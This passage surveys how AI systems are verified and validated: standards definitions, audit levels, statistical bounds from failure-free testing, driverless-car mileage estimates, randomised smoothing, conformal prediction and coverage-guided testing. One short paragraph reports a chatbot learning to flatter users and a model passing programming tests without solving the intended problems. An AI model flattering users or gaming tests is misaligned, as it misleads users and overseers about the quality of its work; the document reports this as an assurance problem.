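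- Memory leaks, where the program opened files without closing them or reserved memory without releasing it. These can cause crashes, corrupted data and unpredictable behaviour.
- Many places where the program did not check that the data it had received were valid. It could therefore load the wrong weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the wrong weights might look plausible. (The appendix blames calls to the C function "free". This is probably a slip for "fread", which reads data from files, because "free" returns no data.)
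- Possible divisions by zero in the training code, which could crash a system that continued training while in use.
- Possible divisions by zero in calculations with decimal numbers, some of them in the function that measures the network's error during training. In C, a division of this kind usually does not stop the program but produces an infinite or undefined value, which can spread to later results.

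The possibility of loading the wrong weights matters most for validation. A test score or proof does not apply to a product that silently loads weights other than those the engineers examined. A robustness proof would not reveal the fault, and testing would reveal it only if the engineers tested the installed product. However, a static-analysis tool warns of what could go wrong, and the appendix gives no case in which one of these faults changed what YOLO detected. Repairing all of them would also not show how well the network recognises a pedestrian.

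Many of these faults can occur only in languages such as C and C++, but much machine-learning software is written in Python, which has other weaknesses. In C, programmers declare each variable's data type, and the compiler rejects many mismatches before the program runs. Python checks types only as it executes each line, so an error in a rarely used part of the code can stay hidden for a long time. Programmers can add notes about types, but Python does not enforce them. Brundage and colleagues found that the main static-analysis tools for Python were linters, which flag suspicious code, and type checkers. They called for urgent work on this gap in tools because developers were already using Python in safety-critical systems such as self-driving vehicles.

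Researchers had tried to define a subset of Python that proof tools could handle, but Brundage and colleagues doubted that machine-learning developers would restrict themselves to one. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that organisations without suitable tools consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language they can verify. Rewriting is expensive, but it is more realistic for the code that runs in a finished vehicle than for experimental code that researchers change every day.

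The appendix ends with three open research problems. Researchers need specifications designed for AI, with mathematics to express them, and new proof techniques that can handle those specifications. They also need to work with machine-learning developers on networks that are easier to verify. The specifications have to come first, since researchers can't design a technique for proving a property until someone has stated it.

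### The two overviews compared

| | Ashmore and colleagues (2019, 2021) | Brundage and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To survey methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its use | To give outsiders better ways to check developers' claims |
| Audience | Mainly engineers and safety assessors | Developers, regulators, standards bodies, funders, academics and civil society |
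| Meaning of "verify" | To gather auditable evidence that a model will meet its requirements on new inputs | To use evidence and arguments to judge whether a claim is likely to be true |
| View of testing | Offers more methods than proof and works on more kinds of model, but has no accepted measure of sufficient coverage | Finds faults that developers miss, especially when outsiders take part, but cannot guarantee that none remain |
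| View of proof | "Irrefutable evidence" of a property, but often remote from real conditions of use | Offers guarantees that testing cannot, but is immature for models and more useful for the code around them |

Ashmore and colleagues wrote mainly for people trying to find their own mistakes, though they also wanted someone independent to recheck the requirements. Brundage and colleagues had to allow for developers who might hide their mistakes. The same evidence can therefore be more useful in one setting than in the other. A score on 10,000 private photographs may tell the developers a great deal, but a customer has to trust that the developers chose the photographs fairly and reported the result honestly.

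A proof doesn't require trusting a sample of inputs, and it ought to be easier to share, because anyone with the network, the property and a suitable tool can rerun the check. But a company may not release the network, in which case the customer still has to rely on the company's word or an auditor's.

### Later definitions of verification and validation

Later overviews have not settled the vocabulary. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed more than 200 papers from 1985 to 2021. It adopted a definition in which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is close to what ISO 9000 calls verification. Under this definition, even the classifier whose specification omits the signs at roadworks could pass validation.

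*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation checks whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, and verification checks whether the system meets the specification. The distinction helps to explain some failures of language models. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter their opinions. Another model found ways to pass programming tests without solving the intended problems, and more tests of the same kind would only have confirmed that it could pass them.

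The Singapore Consensus applies validation to the specification, whereas ISO 9000 and most engineers apply it to the product in its intended use. Both checks are necessary, because reviewing the specification can reveal a bad objective before anyone pays for training, and observing the product in use can reveal needs that nobody specified.

The 2025 edition says formal verification offers "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It suggests proving properties of code that an AI system has written, of the software around a model, or of measures that contain it, since no one could yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, omits the guarantee from its section on the subject and refers instead to limits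 on how likely certain behaviour is. It describes current methods as neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems.

Red teaming, which Brundage and colleagues presented in 2020 as a young practice, has become routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as an accepted core part of risk assessment. One competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. The Consensus still warns that red teams sometimes miss faults and that groups of interacting AI systems are especially hard to test.

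The international standards bodies ISO and IEC divide the subject in yet another way. Their draft ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 (ISO, 2025) uses "verification and validation analysis" for formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and treats testing as a separate activity that these complement. Evaluation here includes benchmarking, which means running a model on a standard set of tasks and scoring it. Most people would call that testing, so a reader who wants the ISO guidance on empirical methods needs both this draft and the companion document on testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) published in November.

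The draft also gives an example of a system's surroundings changing after release. Engineers have tested self-driving cars mainly among cars with human drivers. As more self-driving cars join the road, traffic changes, and the correct result of a test becomes harder to specify in advance. In the process the draft describes, analysis therefore continues after release, and developers return to the design stage when the results require it.

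National standards bodies voted on the draft standard between July and September 2025, and ISO referred it back to the committee in October. ISO registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026 (ISO, 2026), and the web shop of ANSI, the US standards institute, lists ISO's 2026 draft as the most recent version. Developers can use the draft as guidance but should not present it as a published standard.

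### Grading the evidence

Several overviews also try to grade evidence or methods. Batarseh and colleagues scored each paper in their survey out of ten, with one point for each feature it had, such as a real-world application or a comparison with other methods. The scores were meant to help readers choose what to read, and they may do that, but they are a poor measure of how well a method works because two of the ten points depend on whether researchers declared their own work a success.

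In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) propose a hierarchy of evidence for finding bias in AI systems, from basic performance scores to continuous monitoring in use. They also distinguish internal from external validity. A model has internal validity if its behaviour results from the intended design and not from an accident of the data. A model that predicts disease from patients' identification numbers lacks it, however high its score. External validity means the model's performance carries over to other people and conditions. The distinction is useful beyond bias, because more varied test data may reveal a lack of external validity but not necessarily a lack of internal validity.

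*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits. Miles Brundage again led the work, which goes much further than the task force of 2020. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

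The higher the level, the less auditors rely on what the company tells them and the more of the organisation they examine. At the lower levels, their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. They set AAL-2, which requires more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

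These scales measure different things, so a rating on one cannot be converted into a rating on another. An assurance level describes how much an auditor had to rely on the company, so a high level does not mean that the testing was extensive. A flawless mathematical proof could still be part of a low-level audit if the auditor had to take the company's word that the network in the proof was the one in the product.

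Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings should expire, because changes to a system or its use can make them misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should state the assumptions behind it and be withdrawn automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that can change daily.

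## How much a finite number of tests can show

A reader can use a short calculation to decide how much to conclude from a test report with no failures, provided that each test is an independent draw from the operating conditions and the system does not change.

### The bound for a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on one randomly drawn input. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record is unlikely. Testers who want 95% confidence therefore rule out every value of *p* that would have given the clean record a chance of less than 5%. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

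(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *n* is above about 100, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so it then takes about 4,700 tests in all to support the same claim.

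The rule also works for hours of operation if each hour counts as one test. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record at most one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this particular system is below the bound. That chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started, and much of the later argument is about how to take such beliefs into account.

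### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has a target of no more than one failure in a billion hours for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. That figure covers only one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

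In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing to this level would take. Their example was a flight-control program allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy failing at that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

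Butler and Finelli then examined three ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They used data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that each program would keep improving along its own trend and receive ten inputs a second. Finding just the last fault that had to be repaired would then take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

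Another way is redundancy, in which, for example, three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the whole gain depends on independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem required.

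The third way works for only a few systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can run the necessary number of tests in about 16 days. Whether this is feasible depends on how many decisions the system makes during the period the claim covers, and a flight controller makes too many, at ten or more every second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For a tester who starts with no useful belief at all, they derive a simple formula. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

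*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand hours without one. The tester can be 95% confident of only about the next 53 hours. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the tester must already have observed a billion failure-free hours.

A tester with strong prior beliefs could claim more, so Littlewood and Strigini asked where such beliefs might come from. One source is the developer's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* attempts, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of falling short. Another source is mathematical proof, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings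 that may not match reality. They concluded that combining all these sources helps somewhat but leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated test runs practical, which weakens the argument that testing would take too long. Littlewood and Strigini replied that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

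### The mileage estimate for driverless cars

The best-known application of the bound is to driverless cars. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

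This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate near that of human drivers to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had been killed. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Measuring a safer car's death rate would take even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. This conclusion applies to deaths and, to a lesser degree, injuries. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support a claim that a self-driving car matches them. A determined company could already drive that far at the time. Developers have since driven far more, and their records belong with the evidence from operation after release.

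The calculation also uses no information about a car except its mileage. A car with a separately verified emergency-braking system would need the same 275 million miles as a car with no safety engineering. No engineer would treat the two alike, and the main reply to the mileage estimate is based on this objection.

### Letting earlier evidence count

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier evidence, but the usual method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have grounds for anything so detailed. If they choose a convenient curve, its shape adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

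In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the part of their belief they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on this approach, starts with a single claim made by an expert.

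Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Their engineers have a design goal ε, which is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before any road testing they are confident to a degree θ that the car meets this goal. They want to claim that the true rate is no higher than *p*, the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the most pessimistic distribution puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above *p*, which gives

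confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. With θ = 0.9, the engineers begin at 9 to 1 in favour of the car. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test drive has to slightly more than double the odds. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ = 0.1, the engineers begin at 1 to 9, and the test drive must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. With θ = 0.5, the test drive takes about 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND estimate.

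The prior reduces the amount of test driving needed, but it has to be justified. In the 69-million-mile case, the engineers were already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, and the driving raised their confidence in a much weaker claim to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the 90% with simulation and the verification of relatively simple safety subsystems, adjusted for how often similar evidence has been right in the past. That adjustment may need to be large. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) described the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

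The method rests on several further assumptions:

- The probability of a fatal failure is the same for every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect another.
- The car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test.
- The design goal is the best anyone may claim. With this prior, no amount of clean driving supports a rate lower than ε.
- The pessimistic distribution suits the question asked. The worst case for "is the rate below *p*?" differs from the worst case for "what is the average rate?", and using one for the other produces optimistic errors. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst case for yet another question, the probability that software will run without failure in future.

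When deaths have occurred, the pessimism of conservative Bayesian inference greatly increases the number of test miles required. Zhao and colleagues considered a case with 43 deaths and a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's classical method requires about 5 billion miles to support the claim, while conservative Bayesian inference, still with θ = 0.9, requires 79 billion.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the method to systems that engineers have good reason to think contain no faults. If the engineers are 95% confident of this, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A tester without prior beliefs would have only even odds of another *n*. A manufacturer could therefore test for 10,000 hours, run a small fleet for 100,000 hours in the first year and, if none fails, run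 a larger fleet the next year. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has criticised this procedure when it relies on tests and accumulated experience alone, but he accepts it when there is justified confidence to begin with. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the first users bear more risk than later ones.

They do not think anyone can have that initial confidence in a trained network, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough. In their view, the tenfold gain applies to the conventional software that guards the network. This seems right for now, and it limits how useful the reply is for AI. A car maker can use the reply if a simple, verified monitor can stop the car safely whenever the network makes a mistake. If the monitor itself needs a network to perceive the road, much of the advantage is lost.

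### Two conditions that often fail

All these calculations require tests drawn from the operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is demanding and that trying the system out at random does not achieve it.

Suppose a road-sign classifier passes 3,000 tests, three of which involve snow. Its overall failure rate is then below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But at the same confidence, the three snow tests rule out only failure rates above 63% in snow. If a car with this classifier moves to a place where a tenth of all scenes contain snow, it could misread more than six signs in every 100, which would still be consistent with the test results.

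The assumption that tests are independent fails just as easily. Three thousand frames from one drive might show only a few dozen signs, each many times, and would then provide only as much evidence as a few dozen tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated, so that assessors can see how much their claim depends on assuming independence.

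Even deciding whether the system failed can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor lets the car continue, later events show whether that was safe, but if it brakes, a safe stop does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation.

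A monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one, and many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad's main result is that cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still lead an assessor to make dangerously optimistic claims, for much the same reason that a worst case borrowed from another question can.

The other condition is that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that even a repair can undo earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault of any severity, which only another long run without failures can rule out. Retraining an AI system can undo earlier evidence for the same reason.

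Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs after a change, such as a new version or a move to another city. The car has already driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the earlier example. If the engineers are certain that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, well over twice the original distance.

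Despite a favourable belief and 69 million clean miles, the company is worse off than it was at the start because the engineers' strong belief about the design goal applied to the old version. For the new version, they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. If they have direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, they can use that instead.

### Guarantees from sampling plus a theorem

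Random tests are also a poor defence against an attacker, who will look for an input that the tests missed. But for one kind of attack, a method called randomised smoothing can use a theorem to turn a finite number of random trials into a statement about every possible small change to an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the sharpest form of the theorem.

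The method replaces the original classifier with a "smoothed" one. Given an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, asks the original classifier about every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution whose spread, σ, the engineers choose. If the original classifier gives the winning answer on a proportion *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, no change to the image smaller than

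*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is therefore about 0.32.

The radius uses a different measure of distance from the one used earlier for local robustness. Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.32, an attacker can change one value by about 82 steps out of 255, or 100 values by about 8 steps each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change to each value is at most a fifth of a step.

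The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with *p*. Shifting the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the old cloud overlaps the new one. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With this classifier, the old answer's share of the noisy copies after a shift of size *d* is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.16 reduces this share from 90% to about 74%, and a shift of 0.32 reduces it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside, so it covers networks of any size.

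Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling, and the bound for clean records applies again. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, so the largest radius they can guarantee is about 0.86 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, it rises only to about 1.00. This guarantee has a small, known chance of error, unlike a proof about the network itself that covers every input in a set.

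Sampling works well here because the engineers generate the noise themselves. They know its distribution exactly, can draw as many independent samples as they like, and keep the classifier fixed while sampling, so the two conditions that often fail on the road are met here.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one stated. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised certified accuracy by using a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images from noise, to remove the noise before classification. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were ready-made.

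| Guaranteed radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy with a diffusion model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

The guarantee comes with somewhat lower accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of them, but the smoothed version behind the 71.1% score is right on 82.8%. They measured their scores on 1,000 images, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

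*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) let five denoised copies vote instead of relying on one, which raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the images a classifier was trained on. In both cases, the guarantee still covers small changes to the pixels of one image, and it is lost if a company certifies the smoothed classifier and then installs the original one because it is faster.

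### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, a system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The method guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, say 95%.

For a road-sign classifier, engineers would collect 999 labelled photographs that were not used in training. They would score the network's error on each photograph, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct sign, then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as a threshold. For a new photograph, the system returns every sign whose score would be no higher than the threshold if it were the correct one. It may return only "stop" for a clear photograph but four or five signs for a blurred one.

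In general, with *n* calibration examples and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 950 at least 95% of the time. An inaccurate network still meets the guarantee, but it does so by returning large sets, which make its inaccuracy visible.

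Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but it fails in the same circumstances. If the calibration photographs come from summer and the car drives in winter, the order matters and the guarantee no longer holds. The 95% is also an average over all photographs, so a system could leave out the true sign in every snow scene and still meet it if snow is rare enough.

The method still needs many examples when failures must be rare. For an error rate of one in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 calibration examples. With fewer, the threshold lies beyond the worst score they have seen, so the system has to return every possible sign.

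### Rare failures of language models

Small test samples are an especially serious problem for language models because people use these models so much. A model that passes 3,000 safety tests could still fail one request in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion requests. Recent research tries to estimate such failure rates without running a billion tests.

A language model generates its words at random, according to probabilities that the developer can examine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one appeared. A request with a probability of one in 100,000 therefore provides information even though the harmful answer would almost never appear in a test. The highest probability in a sample of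 requests rises in a regular way as the sample grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared two other approaches on small models. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output more often than they normally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. For instance, if testers draw snow scenes 100 times as often as they occur, each failure in snow counts as a hundredth of a failure. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates its tail. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

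These methods give up some certainty to estimate lower failure rates. The 3/*n* bound holds however the system works internally, whereas a forecast also requires the trend to continue beyond the data. Butler and Finelli made a similar criticism of reliability growth models, since researchers can check an extrapolation only at rates they can measure. A forecast over three orders of magnitude is still very useful to a developer about to release a model to millions of people. But it assumes that users' requests will resemble the test requests, and someone trying to make the model misbehave will choose different ones.

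## Controlled tests of trained networks

Applying the statistical bounds requires a way to choose test inputs and decide which outputs are wrong. Sifakis's *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) assigns the first job to a test generator and the second to an "oracle", which can be a program or a human expert. Researchers have devised several combinations of generator and oracle for networks with a single task, such as reading road signs, and measured how well each combination works.

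### Held-out test sets and the ImageNet retest

In the simplest design, developers set aside labelled examples before training and count the network's errors on them afterwards, using the labels as the oracle. The score predicts performance on new inputs only if the developers did not use the test set to choose the network. Famous test sets fail this condition because thousands of researchers repeatedly tune their models in response to their scores. Their models could come to suit those particular examples and no others.

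In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had happened to two of the most widely used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals. They gave online workers instructions like the original ones and paid them to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, then kept 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they kept 2,000. They then ran existing models, some a decade old, on both the old and new images.

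Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its original score had a margin of error of only about 0.4 points, but that margin accounts for random variation in sampling from one source of images, not for a switch to a slightly different source.

Recht and colleagues found little sign that reuse of the test set was to blame. If it were, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. Instead they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

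new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. The researchers could not rule out that reuse of the old test set had caused an equal drop in every model's score, but the data did not fit the most worrying possibility, that years of apparent progress were an illusion.

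"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that classifiers scored lower on its new ImageNet test set probably because the images were slightly harder. To test this, the researchers used crowd workers' votes to build three versions of the new set, all correctly labelled and drawn from the same pool of photographs.

| Share of workers who picked the average image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
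|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of how people selected the images changed the scores by 14 points. The main result came from the version with 73%, which was meant to match the original set's 71%. The match was probably imperfect because it relied on votes from as few as ten workers per image. Some hard images will have received unusually many votes by chance and entered the new set as if they were easier.

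This explanation is more troubling for product validation than test-set reuse would have been, because developers can prevent reuse by restricting access to the test set but cannot as easily ensure that their test images are as hard as those the product will process. Recht and colleagues failed to match the difficulty of the original images even though they were trying to follow a documented procedure. The ranking of networks is more dependable than their scores, so a held-out test is better for choosing between two networks than for predicting how often either will fail.

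### Metamorphic testing

Labels are expensive, and some tasks have no single right answer. Two good drivers, for example, may hold the steering wheel at slightly different angles on the same bend. Metamorphic testing avoids these problems by comparing the network's outputs with each other instead of with labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

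DeepTest, the tool that adds artificial fog to road images, works this way. According to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, it expects the same result with the fog, or with added lens distortion, as without. Let *F*(*x*) be the steering angle that the network chooses for image *x*, and let *T*(*x*) be the same image with fog. The test passes if

|*F*(*T*(*x*)) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the largest difference the tester will accept. Nobody has to know the correct angle for either image. DeepRoad, a related tool, produces the altered pictures with a generative network that can turn a dry road into a rainy or snowy one.

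The condition resembles local robustness, but the change to the image now represents something that can happen on the road. However, the results apply only to the images tested. Choosing the relation also requires knowledge of the task. Fog should not change the direction a car steers, but it should change the car's speed, so the same test would be wrong for a network that controls the accelerator. As with local robustness, a network can pass by making the same error on the original and changed images.

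In *FuzzInsight* (2026), Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them with fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness or contrast. They counted each altered image that the network then misclassified as a failure. One of their networks read German road signs and was right on about 99.7% of the ordinary test images. For about 83% of the signs it had read correctly, their best search strategy produced at least one altered image that the network misread.

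That figure overstates the danger to an unknown degree. Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on the change to the pixels, because real fog changes nearly all of them. But if the fog is thick enough to hide the sign, a wrong answer doesn't show a fault in the network. Generated tests commonly have this weakness. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), Guo, Tao and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people and programs checked the output of several test generators. The generators often produced images that no longer matched their original labels. The automatic checks mostly agreed with the human ones, but they did poorly on complex data sets and on unusual images that were still valid.

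### Neuron coverage and guided fuzzing

A tester who can produce endless foggy images needs to know which ones to try and when to stop. Testers of ordinary software use code coverage for this, and the 2017 paper *DeepXplore* proposed an equivalent for neural networks, called neuron coverage. A network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number for every input. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold *t*:

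neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons).

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. With a threshold of 0, one input covers four of the six, or 67%. At 0.75, the same input covers only one, or 17%. Neuron coverage therefore depends heavily on the threshold the tester picks.

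Neuron coverage can at least distinguish between test sets in a way that code coverage can't. *DeepXplore* ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, through three networks and found neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. Later measures divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach. Surprise coverage instead measures how far a network's internal activity on each test input is from its activity on the training data, then calculates how much of the range of distances the tests cover.

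Fuzzing uses these measures to guide the search for failures. A fuzzing program picks an image from a queue, alters it, and runs the network on it. The program records a failure if the network's answer becomes wrong, and returns the altered image to the queue if the answer stays right but coverage rises. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the tool TensorFuzz brought this method to neural networks. A later tool, DeepHunter, added new ways to alter the inputs.

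Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing the next image from the queue. They tried every combination on four data sets, which made 84 set-ups. The coverage measure had little effect on the results but a large effect on the running time. The fastest measure needed about two hours per data set on average, and the slowest more than two days. On a data set of everyday objects, guiding the tests with the fastest measure produced a higher score on the slowest measure (79.8%) than guiding them with the slowest measure itself (75.8%).

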